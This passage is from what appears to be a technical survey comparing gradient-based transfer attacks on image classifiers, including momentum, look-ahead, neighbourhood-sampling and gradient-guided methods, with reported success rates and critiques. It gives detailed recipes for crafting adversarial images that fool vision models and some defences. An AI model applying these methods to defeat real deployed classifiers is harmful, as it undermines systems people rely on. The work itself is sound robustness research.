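The largest test of the two methods is in Wan and Huang (2023), *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction*, which uses 10,000 images and ten steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM raised the average success rate against three other normally trained networks from MI-FGSM's 42.5% to 48.6%, but lowered it from 10.5% to 10.2% against three adversarially trained networks. When the attacks used four surrogates at once against seven defences, NI-FGSM averaged 29.5% and MI-FGSM 31.1%. The benefit therefore seems to be limited to victims trained like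 the surrogate.

Looking ahead improved transfer while changing the image less, so a larger perturbation cannot explain the benefit. The image-quality scores that Zhao and colleagues report correspond to an average change of about 12.7 units per pixel for NI-FGSM and 14.6 for MI-FGSM. The smaller change would fit with the corrected gradients making pixels reverse direction more often.

### The look-ahead point is not where the image lands

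In Nesterov's method, $x_t+\alpha\mu v_t$ is exactly where the next step would end if the new gradient were zero. NI-FGSM breaks this link, because its jump is proportional to the accumulated gradient while its actual step uses only the sign. Suppose that three pixels have accumulated gradients of +6, +0.5 and −0.1, measured in multiples of the average size of one gradient's entries, with α = 1.6 and μ = 1:

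| Accumulated gradient | +6.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead jump | +9.6 | +0.8 | −0.16 |
| Step if the sign stays the same | +1.6 | +1.6 | −1.6 |

The jump sends the first pixel six times too far and hardly moves the third.

The length of the jump depends on how the gradient is normalised. Literally dividing by the L1 norm makes the absolute values of each gradient's entries sum to 1. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so even after nine steps the jump averages at most 0.00005 of a brightness unit per value. The gradient there would be practically the same as at the current image, and NI-FGSM would behave like MI-FGSM. Since the two methods' measured results differ by several percentage points, the code presumably uses another scale, such as dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum.

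That substitution has no effect on MI-FGSM, because multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the signs unchanged. In NI-FGSM it makes the jump 268,203 times longer. After nine steps the jump would average about 5 units per value if the gradients were at right angles to one another, and up to 14.4 if they all pointed in the same direction. Anyone who implements NI-FGSM from the printed formula should check this first.

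The mismatch also weakens the argument from Nesterov's theory. Nesterov proved in 1983 that, for a smooth convex function without constraints, the error after $k$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$, compared with $1/k$ for ordinary gradient descent. The proof relies on steps that shrink as the gradient does. Such steps let the position settle near 10 in the example above, but a pixel in NI-FGSM always moves by 1.6, so it cannot slow down near a peak. A look-ahead gradient can only make the total change sign sooner. The classifier's loss is also not concave in the pixels, and the attack stops after ten steps.

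Even a valid guarantee would concern only how quickly the surrogate's loss rises, not whether the example transfers.

### Looking ahead along the previous gradient

NI-FGSM looks ahead along the whole accumulated gradient. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether that is the best direction and tried the most recent gradient instead. If $\tilde g_{t-1}$ is the gradient from the previous step, the attack computes

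$$\tilde x_t=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,\tilde g_{t-1},\qquad \tilde g_t=\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t,y),$$

and then adds $\tilde g_t/\|\tilde g_t\|_1$ to the running total as before. The total that determines the sign step still contains every past gradient, and only the look-ahead ignores the older ones. The cost stays at one gradient evaluation per step. (Zhao and colleagues print the rule with the gradient at the previous image instead of the previous look-ahead point, which would require a second evaluation.)

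Wang, Lin and colleagues call this attack PI-FGSM, for "pre-gradient guided". Xie and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the unrelated patch-wise iterative attack of Gao and colleagues, which takes the part of a pixel's update that exceeds the budget and spreads it over neighbouring pixels. In Zhao and colleagues' tables, "PI" is the look-ahead attack. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, "PI-FGSM" is the patch-wise one, even though Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both the benchmark and the look-ahead paper.

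These are the average success rates that Wang, Lin and colleagues measured from Inception-v3, over three normally trained and three adversarially trained victims:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 47.8% | 10.8% |
| Previous-gradient look-ahead | 10 | 56.1% | 12.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 67.4% | 17.0% |

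Looking ahead along the previous gradient improved on NI-FGSM by slightly more than NI-FGSM had improved on MI-FGSM, without extra computation. When the attacker used four surrogates against adversarially trained victims, this version averaged 42.5%, compared with 33.0% for both MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM.

Faster optimisation does not explain this. On the four surrogates themselves, the previous-gradient version never did better than NI-FGSM and did slightly worse on two. The differences are under one percentage point, but they are evidence against the argument that looking ahead helps transfer by raising the surrogate's loss more efficiently.

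### EMI-FGSM averages gradients along a line

The enhanced momentum method, EMI-FGSM, appears in the same paper. Instead of one look-ahead point, it uses $N$ points on a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient $\bar g_{t-1}$:

$$\bar x_t[i]=x_t^{adv}+c_i\,\bar g_{t-1},\qquad \bar g_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(\bar x_t[i],y)$$

The attack normalises $\bar g_t$, adds it to the running total and takes a sign step. The standard setting is $N$ = 11, with coefficients $c_i$ spaced evenly from −7 to 7 in steps of 1.4. These coefficients multiply a gradient whose scale depends on the implementation, so the formula alone does not determine how far away the outermost points are in brightness units.

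Despite its origin, EMI-FGSM looks backwards as much as forwards. Five of the 11 points lie ahead of the current image, five lie behind it, and the middle one is the image itself. On a parabola, the gradients at two points equally far ahead and behind average to the gradient at the centre:

$$\tfrac12\big[\nabla J(x+cd)+\nabla J(x-cd)\big]=\nabla J(x)$$

Nesterov's correction therefore cancels out, and EMI-FGSM would overshoot on the simple loss above exactly as plain momentum does. Its advantage must come from features of the loss surface that a parabola lacks, such as small bumps that averaging smooths out. This makes EMI-FGSM more like methods that sample a neighbourhood in all directions than like NI-FGSM.

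The paper's main result is that EMI-FGSM gains an average of 11.1 percentage points over NI-FGSM. That average covers seven models, including the surrogate, which both attacks fool on every image. On the other six models the average gain is 12.9 points, with 19.6 on the normally trained networks and 6.3 on the adversarially trained ones. But EMI-FGSM computes 11 times as many gradients as NI-FGSM.

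Wang, Lin and colleagues also varied the parts of the method one at a time:

- **Number of points.** With one point, EMI-FGSM is MI-FGSM. Transfer rose quickly up to 11 points and only slightly after that.
- **Width of the interval.** Transfer rose until the bound reached 3, stayed about level from 4 to 7 and declined slightly beyond 7.
- **Spacing.** Even spacing, uniform random sampling and Gaussian sampling gave success rates on Inception-v4 of 74.4%, 74.7% and 73.0%. The paper's main results give 72.7% for even spacing with the same settings, so these differences are too small to matter.
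- **Direction.** Points along the accumulated gradient gave considerably lower transfer than points along the previous gradient. Random points around the image also did considerably worse on normally trained victims, but slightly better on adversarially trained ones.

The comparison of directions is the most interesting but the least controlled, because the random points stay within 1.6 units of the current image in every colour value, whereas the points on the line can lie much farther away. The width of the interval affects transfer, so some of the apparent effect of direction could be due to distance.

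### Predicting with a real step

Wan and Huang's attack avoids NI-FGSM's mismatch by making its prediction with an actual sign step. They start from a comparison with differential equations. If one ignores the sign and the clipping, I-FGSM follows the path of steepest ascent by Euler's method, which uses the slope at the start of each interval for the whole interval. The improved Euler method takes a trial step, measures the slope at the end and averages the two slopes. Writing $\hat g(x)$ for the L1-normalised gradient at $x$, the attack is

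$$x^{pre}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\hat g(x_t^{adv}))\},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\hat g(x_t^{adv})+\hat g(x^{pre}))\}.$$

With $K$ predictions per step it needs $T(K+1)$ gradient evaluations, or 20 at the usual setting of $K$ = 1.

The algorithm comes from the analogy, but the analogy explains transfer poorly. Taking more, smaller steps also makes I-FGSM follow the exact path of steepest ascent more closely, but this often makes its examples transfer worse.

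The most informative result comes from the one-step version, which computes the gradient at the clean image and at the FGSM image, adds them after normalisation, and makes one full-budget jump from the clean image. With these two gradient evaluations, Wan and Huang achieved an average success rate of 45.3% on the three normally trained victims, compared with 26.2% for FGSM and 42.5% for ten-step MI-FGSM. The perturbation is as large as FGSM's and is also applied in one step, so only its direction can explain the improvement over FGSM. This supports the view that momentum works largely by averaging gradients, at least for normally trained victims. Against adversarially trained victims, the success rate barely changed, from 7.2% to 7.5%. Transfer improved with up to about three predictions, then declined as more were added.

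The gains are smaller in the iterative versions. On Inception-v4, prediction-correction raised I-FGSM from 24.7% to 27.6%, MI-FGSM from 47.9% to 51.9% and NI-FGSM from 55.0% to 60.7%. Wan and Huang report that the gains generally persist when both attacks use the same number of gradient evaluations. For I-FGSM, this comparison is between five corrected steps and ten ordinary ones. I-FGSM can transfer better with fewer steps, so the correction may not account for all of the gain.

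IE-FGSM is similar and is also named after Euler's method. As Wang, Ge and colleagues describe it, the attack averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at an anticipated point in the current gradient's direction. *Looking From the Future* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the prediction to several steps. Before each real step, the attack runs an ordinary attack $Q$ steps forward and sums the normalised gradients with weights $\beta^q$. It then returns to the point where that run began and moves by the sign of the weighted sum. GI-FGSM also uses a preliminary run, but only once, at the start. Ying, Li and colleagues repeat the run at every step because, they argue, the influence of a single early run fades as later gradients accumulate.

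### How much history the look-ahead should use

A look-ahead can use any number of past gradients, from only the most recent one to all of them. Zhao and colleagues varied this number from 1, which is the previous-gradient version, to 100, which is NI-FGSM in a 100-iteration run. Transfer was best at 1 and fell further as the look-ahead used more past gradients. When they compared the attacks throughout a run, NI-FGSM was ahead only at the beginning, when it had few past gradients to use.

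Old gradients may be a poor guide to where to look next, because each describes the loss at a point the image has since left. Wang, Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the accumulated gradient contains too much information from earlier steps to describe the current surroundings.

However, staleness does not always make old gradients less useful, because MI-FGSM transfers best when its running total gives them the same weight as new ones. In that total, old gradients help show what all the gradients have in common. Looking ahead along the same total adds no new direction and only moves the point where the gradient is computed farther along the attack's current path.

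A rough calculation supports this distinction. Assume, as in the earlier estimate for MI-FGSM, that the normalised gradients are equal in length and orthogonal. The total after ten gradients then has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the total after nine, but only 0.32 with the ninth gradient alone. NI-FGSM therefore predicts the attack's direction far better than the previous-gradient version, yet it transfers less well. If accurately forecasting the next move were what improved transfer, NI-FGSM should transfer better.

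The decline in this experiment could come from looking too far ahead instead of from using old information. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues give, adding more past gradients also makes the jump longer. Under the same assumption of right angles, a sum of 100 equally long gradients is ten times as long as one gradient, and it is longer still if the gradients partly agree. EMI-FGSM's slight decline with very wide intervals also suggests that distance matters.

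Two further experiments would separate the effect of the gradients' age from that of the jump's length. The first would rescale every look-ahead jump to the same length and vary only the number of past gradients used to compute it. The second would use only the latest gradient and vary the jump from one to ten times its usual length. If transfer fell only in the first, the age of the gradients would be responsible, and NI-FGSM would need a shorter memory for its look-ahead. If transfer fell only in the second, a shorter jump along the full accumulated gradient might work just as well.

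## Averaging and comparing gradients in a neighbourhood

Momentum and look-ahead mostly use gradients from points that the attack visits or is about to visit. Another group of attacks samples random points around the current image and averages the gradients there. These attacks compute about 20 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, but they transfer much better to adversarially trained victims, on which momentum and look-ahead achieve little.

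### The mean gradient is the gradient of a blurred loss

Let $r$ be random noise whose value at each pixel is uniform between −ρ and ρ. Averaging the loss over this noise gives a blurred version of it:

$$J_\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[J(x+r,y)\big]$$

A small shift of $x$ shifts every sampled point by the same amount, so one can differentiate inside the average:

$$\nabla J_\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla J(x+r,y)\big]$$

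The mean gradient over a neighbourhood is therefore exactly the gradient of the blurred loss. (This step needs a loss without sudden jumps. Ordinary image classifiers satisfy this, since their losses have kinks but no breaks.) For a single pixel, the slope of the blurred loss depends only on the two ends of the window:

$$J_\rho'(x)=\frac{J(x+\rho)-J(x-\rho)}{2\rho}$$

Take a loss with a broad hill centred on 20 and a peak at 4 that is only two units wide:

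$$J(x)=15-\tfrac12|x-20|+3\max(0,\,1-|x-4|)$$

With ρ = 5, the slopes are:

| Position | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.00 | 8.25 | 8.75 | 9.50 | 12.50 | 15.00 |
| Slope of the loss | +0.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 (top) |
| Slope of the blurred loss | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0 (top) |

An attack that starts at 0 and climbs the original loss in small steps gets stuck at 4, because the loss starts to fall just beyond that point. The blurred loss keeps rising from 0 to 20. Blurring cuts the narrow peak's height from 3 to 0.3, but lowers the top of the broad hill only from 15 to 13.75.

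Blurring removes narrow peaks, whether or not other models share them. It therefore improves transfer only if the peaks unique to the surrogate tend to be narrower than those it shares with victim models.

Unlike this example, real images have hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Almost every sample therefore lies at about the same distance from the current image, with a root-mean-square difference of about ρ/√3 per pixel, and hardly any lie close to it. An attack also has time to compute gradients at only a few samples, so it estimates the mean gradient imperfectly. If any two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.05, as assumed earlier for momentum, the mean of five gradients has a similarity of 0.46 with their common component. This rises to 0.72 with 20 gradients and 0.85 with 50, and each additional gradient helps less than the one before.

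### Variance tuning

Wang and He, in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, use the neighbourhood mean to correct the gradient in MI-FGSM. They define the "gradient variance" at $x$ as

$$V(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x+r_i,y)-\nabla J(x,y).$$

This "variance" is the mean gradient of the image's neighbourhood minus the image's own gradient, not a variance in the statistical sense. The standard settings are $N$ = 20 samples and a radius of 1.5ε, or 24 brightness units, so the sampled points can lie well outside the perturbation budget.

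The attack, VMI-FGSM, starts with the running total $g_0$ and the stored correction $v_0$ both at zero. Each step has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient $d_t$ at the current image.
2. Add the stored correction to it, normalise the result and update the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{d_t+v_t}{\|d_t+v_t\|_1}$$

3. Compute the gradients at 20 random points around the current image and store $v_{t+1}=V(x_t^{adv})$ for the next step.
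4. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the sign of $g_{t+1}$.

This takes 21 gradient evaluations per step and 210 over ten steps. The attack never uses the correction it computes in the tenth step, so an implementation that skips it needs only 190. VNI-FGSM adds the same correction to NI-FGSM.

Wang and He tested these attacks with four surrogates. Averaged over the twelve pairs with a normally trained victim and the twelve with an adversarially trained one, the success rates are:

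| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 48.7% | 14.8% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 54.0% | 14.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 70.3% | 35.0% |
| VNI-FGSM | 210 | 74.9% | 36.0% |

Variance tuning more than doubles success on adversarially trained victims, whereas looking ahead slightly lowers it. Variance tuning also helps against victims whose architecture differs from the surrogate's. In the 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, VMI-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled the vision transformer ViT on 31.9% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients along a line, fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 more often than VMI-FGSM did (84.7% against 70.8%), but fooled ViT less often (25.2% against 31.9%).

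Wang and He also varied the radius and the number of samples, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Even a radius of 0.2ε, about three brightness units, improved transfer considerably. Success peaked at 1.5ε on normally trained victims but was still rising at that radius on adversarially trained ones. Transfer rose substantially up to 20 samples and only slowly after that, as the calculation above would suggest.

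### The correction comes from the previous image

In step 2, the correction $v_t$ comes from the neighbourhood of the previous image, not the current one. The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues prints a different rule, which adds the correction from the current image. (It also defines the neighbourhood with a radius of ε instead of 1.5ε.) Let $m_t$ be the mean gradient around the current image. The two rules then add the following vectors to the total, before normalisation:

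$$\text{original: } d_t-d_{t-1}+m_{t-1}\qquad\qquad \text{review: } d_t+(m_t-d_t)=m_t$$

In the review's version, the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the plain neighbourhood mean. The two rules can even give steps in opposite directions. For example, if a pixel has $d_{t-1}=4$, $m_{t-1}=1$, $d_t=-2$ and $m_t=0.5$, the original rule adds −5 and the review's version adds +0.5.

Over several steps, much of this difference cancels. With μ = 1 and no normalisation, each gradient that the original rule adds in one step is subtracted in the next, which leaves

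$$g_{t+1}=d_t+\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}m_s .$$

The total contains every earlier neighbourhood mean plus one raw gradient from the current image. Averaging 20 poorly aligned gradients produces a vector much shorter than a single gradient. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.05, the raw gradient is about three times as long as a mean, so it dominates the first few steps. Gradients also grow quickly at the start of an attack, so normalisation divides each step by a different length, which prevents the early raw gradients from cancelling fully.

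The original rule has the same form as stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), a training method that Wang and He cite as background. SVRG subtracts an old gradient from a new one computed on the same training example. The two are usually similar, so most of their noise cancels. But an attack's raw gradients at different steps are almost unrelated, so subtracting one from another increases the noise.

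The plain mean should therefore work better, and there is some evidence that it does. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline, and with a ResNet-50 surrogate it averaged 63.7% on eight other models, compared with 48.1% for VMI-FGSM. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the plain mean probably used the paper's default radius of 2ε rather than 1.5ε. But nothing in Wang and He's tests suggests that a slightly wider radius could add 15 points across a mix of target models.

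These results also suggest that the review's experiments used the original rule and that only its printed formula differs. The review's success rates for VMI-FGSM from ResNet-50 are 57.3% on Inception-v3 and 31.9% on ViT, almost the same as the 58.1% and 31.3% that Niu and colleagues report. Using the plain mean should have produced considerably higher rates.

### Gradient relevance

Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, object that a correction from the previous image cannot accurately describe how the loss changes around the current one. Their Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) samples the current neighbourhood and uses the cosine similarity between the image's own gradient $d_t$ and the neighbourhood mean $m_t$ to decide how to mix them:

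$$s_t=\frac{d_t\cdot m_t}{\|d_t\|_2\|m_t\|_2},\qquad w_t=s_t\,d_t+(1-s_t)\,m_t$$

The attack normalises $w_t$ and adds it to the momentum total. The image's own gradient gets most of the weight when the two gradients agree, and the neighbourhood mean gets most of it when they differ, because the mean reflects 20 points instead of one. Zhu and colleagues adapted the idea from attention, the mechanism transformers use to weigh pieces of information by how well they match a query. GRA also takes smaller steps for pixels whose direction keeps changing.

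Consider an image with two pixels and the gradient $d$ = (4, −3):

| Neighbourhood mean $m$ | Cosine similarity $s$ | Mixed gradient $w$ | Direction of second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.8, 1.4) | 0.60 | (4.32, −1.24) | Down, as in $d$ |
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | (4.00, 1.32) | Up, as in $m$ |

In both rows, the two gradients have opposite signs at the second pixel. The result takes the sign of the image's own gradient when the similarity is 0.60, and that of the neighbourhood mean when it is 0.28. If the similarity were negative, the formula would subtract part of the image's own gradient.

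GRA transfers better than variance tuning (VMI-FGSM). With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, GRA's attack success rate averaged 84.0% on three normally trained victims and 52.0% on three adversarially trained ones, compared with 66.7% and 27.2% for VMI-FGSM. Larger perturbations probably do not explain why neighbourhood sampling works, because Zhu and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM both changed pixels by 10 to 11 units on average.

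It is much less clear that the relevance weighting explains the improvement. GRA samples within 3.5ε, more than twice the radius of variance tuning, and it also changes the step size. The ablation study varies the number of samples, the radius and the strength of the step-size decay, but it never replaces the weighting with a plain mean. The only test of the weighting itself compares GRA with a version that computes a separate similarity for each of the 20 samples. This finer weighting did not help, averaging 75.7% over four surrogates and seven models, including the surrogates themselves, compared with 76.4% for the single similarity. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the separate similarities introduce too much local detail, but a difference of 0.7 points is too small to need much explanation.

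The benefit of GRA's weighting is also doubtful in theory. If the image's own gradient were no more informative than each sample's, its ideal weight would be 1 in 21, or about 0.05. With the same assumed cosine similarity of 0.05 between gradients, GRA would give it a weight of 0.16. The mixed gradient would then have a similarity of 0.68 with the common component, slightly below the plain mean's 0.72. The weighting can help only if the image's gradient contains useful information that the samples' gradients lack.

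The wider radius probably contributes more. GRA's success peaked at 3.5ε on all seven models, and VMI-FGSM's success on adversarially trained victims was still rising at 1.5ε. Zhu and colleagues argue that the weighting allows GRA to benefit from such a large neighbourhood, which is plausible but untested.

GRA also needs fewer samples. With five per step (60 gradient evaluations in total), it fooled Inception-v4 on 78.1% of images and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 on 24.8%. VNI-FGSM, with 20 samples per step (210 evaluations), fooled them on 76.5% and 18.8%.

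### Gradient-guided sampling

Random samples are mostly uninformative about where the attack is going, because each pixel's noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Niu and colleagues instead use each sample's gradient to choose the direction of the next sample. Before the attack begins, their method, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), draws one random noise pattern $\tilde g_0$, which stands in for the missing previous gradient at the first sample of every step. Each attack step then has two parts:

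1. For each sample $i$ from 1 to 20, draw fresh noise $p_i$ between −ζ and ζ, discard its signs and use those of the previous gradient instead:

$$\hat x_i=x_t^{adv}+|p_i|\odot\operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1}),\qquad \tilde g_i=\nabla J(\hat x_i,y)$$

2. Add the 20 gradients together, normalise the sum, add it to the momentum total and take an ordinary sign step.

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The standard radius is ζ = 2ε, or 32 units. If the noise for two pixels is 10 and 25 and the previous gradient has signs (+, −), the next sample moves them by +10 and −25. Every sample starts from the current image, so the samples do not drift away from it. The method needs 20 gradient evaluations per step, one fewer than GRA, because it does not compute a gradient at the current image.

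Niu and colleagues explain the method as a balance between exploitation, which means reaching a high loss on the surrogate, and exploration, which means finding a flat region that suits other models too. In their account, MI-FGSM increases the loss quickly but ends on sharp peaks. Random sampling finds flatter regions, but its gradients point in inconsistent directions, so it ends at a lower loss. Guided samples keep the random distances but lie in directions that increase the loss.

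They tested this by changing only how the samples get their directions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Direction of each sample | Success on the surrogate | Average over eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Sum of all earlier sample gradients | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Previous sample gradient only | 99.3% | 79.9% |

The large difference between the last two rows is also relevant to the look-ahead attacks. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on look-ahead history could not separate the effect of the gradients' age from that of the jump's length. In this ablation, using more history still lowers performance by 21 percentage points. Jump length doesn't explain the drop, because all three versions draw their distances from the same distribution, and neither does age, because all the gradients come from the neighbourhood of the same image. The most likely cause is a loss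 of variety: once the sum contains ten gradients, adding one more seldom changes its signs, so the later samples all move the pixels in the same directions and produce similar gradients. Niu and colleagues observed this increased similarity directly.

The exploitation half of the explanation has weaker support. In plots averaged over 32 images, examples from GGS had a higher loss than those from other sampling attacks, both on the surrogate and on other models. However, a simpler explanation would also fit these results. GGS may work because it averages many gradients from heavily perturbed images, regardless of how high a peak the attack reaches. The absolute value of its noise averages 16 units per pixel, so a typical guided sample is the current image after a full-budget FGSM step, with some randomness in the step's length. Wan and Huang's one-step attack already benefited from a single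 gradient at the FGSM image.

The advantage of GGS holds for all three surrogates that Niu and colleagues used. The table gives average success on the eight models other than the surrogate, three of which are adversarially trained:

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | Inception-v3 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 28.6% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 48.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% |
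| ANDA | 60.3% | 53.9% | 65.9% |
| GRA | 70.5% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| GGS | 79.9% | 65.4% | 81.3% |

The same settings also helped somewhat with targeted attacks. With examples crafted on ResNet-50, GGS succeeded on an average of 8.5% of images across the other eight models, compared with 1.2% for GRA and almost none for MI-FGSM.

GGS does not outperform other attacks in every test. Over ten runs with different random seeds, it clearly beat neighbourhood conditional sampling when the examples were crafted on ResNet-50 or ViT-B, but both had a success rate of about 70% when the examples were crafted on Inception-v3. GRA did better against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, succeeding 46.2% of the time compared with 42.1% for GGS. GRA's wider random noise may help its examples survive that kind of defence.

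### Other ways to choose the points

ANDA, from *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (2024), estimates a normal distribution of perturbations instead of following a single one, on the idea that the spread of good perturbations describes the surroundings of a maximum, much as sampled gradients do. In the table above, ANDA falls between VMI-FGSM and GRA for every surrogate. It trails GRA mainly on adversarially trained victims. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it came within about a percentage point of GRA on two normally trained networks, DenseNet-121 and PiT-B, but fooled the three adversarially trained ones on only 50.2% of images on average, compared with 69.9% for GRA.

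The frequency-guided sample relevance attack (FGSRA) produces neighbours by changing the image's frequency components, whereas GRA adds independent noise to each pixel. Independent noise has the same average strength at every spatial frequency, but most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies, which carry shading and large shapes. Randomly rescaling the frequency components therefore alters shading and large shapes more than pixel noise does. In Niu and colleagues' tests, a related frequency-domain method, SSM, averaged 71.3% from ResNet-50 on the eight other models, about eight points more than plain random sampling. The two methods may not have used the same number of copies, however.

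Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) averages gradients along a straight line from a black image to the current one. Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, take this average from integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each pixel contributes to a model's prediction. For an output $f$, a black image $b$ and 20 points on the line, the value for pixel $i$ is

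$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac1{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{20}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attack adds the normalised result to a momentum total and takes a sign step. With its default of 25 steps, it needs 500 gradient evaluations. Ma and colleagues define $f$ as a class probability but add the sign step. An untargeted attack must lower the true class's probability, so an implementer has to reverse the sign or replace $f$ with the loss.

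The factor $x_i-b_i$ has little effect on the attack. A pixel's brightness above black is never negative and changes by at most 16 units, so the factor rarely alters the sign of the pixel's total. In practice, MIG averages the gradients of 20 copies of the image at 5%, 10% and so on, up to 100% of its brightness. It closely resembles the scale-invariant method of Lin and colleagues, which uses copies at full, half, quarter and lower brightness.

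Ma and colleagues justify MIG partly by "implementation invariance", which means that two networks with the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients. Ordinary gradients also have this property, because a function's derivative does not depend on the function's implementation. The property therefore cannot explain why MIG transfers better than an attack based on ordinary gradients. Their other argument is that integrated gradients are more similar across models than ordinary gradients are, which is more relevant to transfer.

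With the vision transformer DeiT-B as the surrogate, MIG's average success rate was 30 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's on convolutional victims and 22 points higher on transformers. Its advantage was smaller with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The results in the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, excluding those on the surrogate itself, average 33.1% for MI-FGSM, 43.6% for MIG, 48.8% for VMI-FGSM and 65.4% for GRA.

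### Noise sampling as input augmentation

Many transfer attacks randomly transform the image before computing each gradient, as in training-data augmentation. The diverse-inputs method resizes and pads it, and the translation-invariant method shifts it. If $T$ is the random transformation, these attacks perform gradient ascent on the average loss $\mathbb{E}_T[J(T(x),y)]$. Setting $T(x)=x+r$, where $r$ is random noise, gives the blurred loss, so averaging over noise is a form of input augmentation. Zhao and colleagues classify variance tuning as input augmentation and test it without momentum, as they do every attack in that category.

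This classification matters because it changes the baseline. Zhao and colleagues compared variance tuning with the diverse-inputs method at different numbers of image copies, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim:

| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse inputs | 1 | 65.38% |
| Variance tuning | 20 | 68.62% |
| Diverse inputs | 20 | 76.46% |

Variance tuning trails by almost eight points when both attacks use the same number of copies. With 5,000 test images, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Variance tuning leads by three points when the numbers of copies differ, but that lead requires 20 times as many gradient evaluations.

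Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to input diversity, which they measure as the change that a transformation causes in the model's top score. The change is 0.23 for resizing and padding and only 0.00009 for noise. But the measure does not rank the other attacks well. Its value for brightness scaling is about four times that for noise, yet noise transferred better to all four undefended victims in their main experiment. They also report a negative value for one transformation, which suggests that they average signed changes. If noise raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, these changes would cancel and the average would understate the effect of noise on the model.

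Resizing's advantage over noise depends on the victim. In the main experiment, which used a ResNet-50 surrogate and five copies for each attack, resizing scored 99.1% against VGG-19 and noise scored 92.5%, but the gap was much smaller against ViT (36.9% to 35.9%). Noise did better against DiffPure, with 19.1% to resizing's 16.1%.

Wang and He's results show a similar pattern. Adding variance tuning to MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 raised average success by 26 points on normally trained victims and by 16 on adversarially trained ones. When the attack already combined resizing, translation and brightness scaling, variance tuning added only 5 points on normally trained victims but still added 16 on adversarially trained ones. Part of the smaller gain is a ceiling effect, since the combined attack already succeeded on 81% of images against normally trained victims. Still, noise seems largely interchangeable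 with other augmentations against normally trained victims, but adds something they don't against adversarially trained ones.

The samples in gradient-guided sampling (GGS) depend on gradients computed just beforehand, so GGS differs from ordinary augmentation, which draws its transformations independently of the loss. The smoothing identity also does not strictly apply to GGS, because the identity assumes noise that is independent of the image.

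An attacker can also combine guided sampling with resizing by transforming each sample before computing its gradient, which requires no additional evaluations. From ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues measured an average of 45.5% on the eight other models for diverse inputs alone, 79.9% for GGS alone and 89.1% for the two together. The increase from 79.9% to 89.1% shows that resizing has a benefit that guided noise does not provide. The much larger gain over diverse inputs alone is harder to interpret, because that baseline apparently used one copy per step, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it would have done considerably better with 20.

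## Penalising the gradient norm to reach flat maxima

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood removes narrow peaks from the loss as a side effect. Other attacks include flatness explicitly in their objective. They search for a flat maximum, a region where the surrogate's loss is high and changes little when the input changes slightly. The idea comes from research on training, where Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber linked flat minima to good generalisation in 1997.

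### What counts as flat

Suppose that the surrogate's loss has two peaks along one pixel, a sharp one at 1 and a broad one at −1:

$$J_{sharp}(x)=10-40(x-1)^2,\qquad J_{broad}(x)=8-2(x+1)^2$$

On the surrogate, an adversarial example does better at the sharp maximum, where the loss is 10, than at the broad one, where it is 8. But if the victim's loss has the same shape shifted 0.3 to one side, the example at the sharp maximum has a loss of 6.4 on the victim, while the one at the broad maximum has a loss of 7.82.

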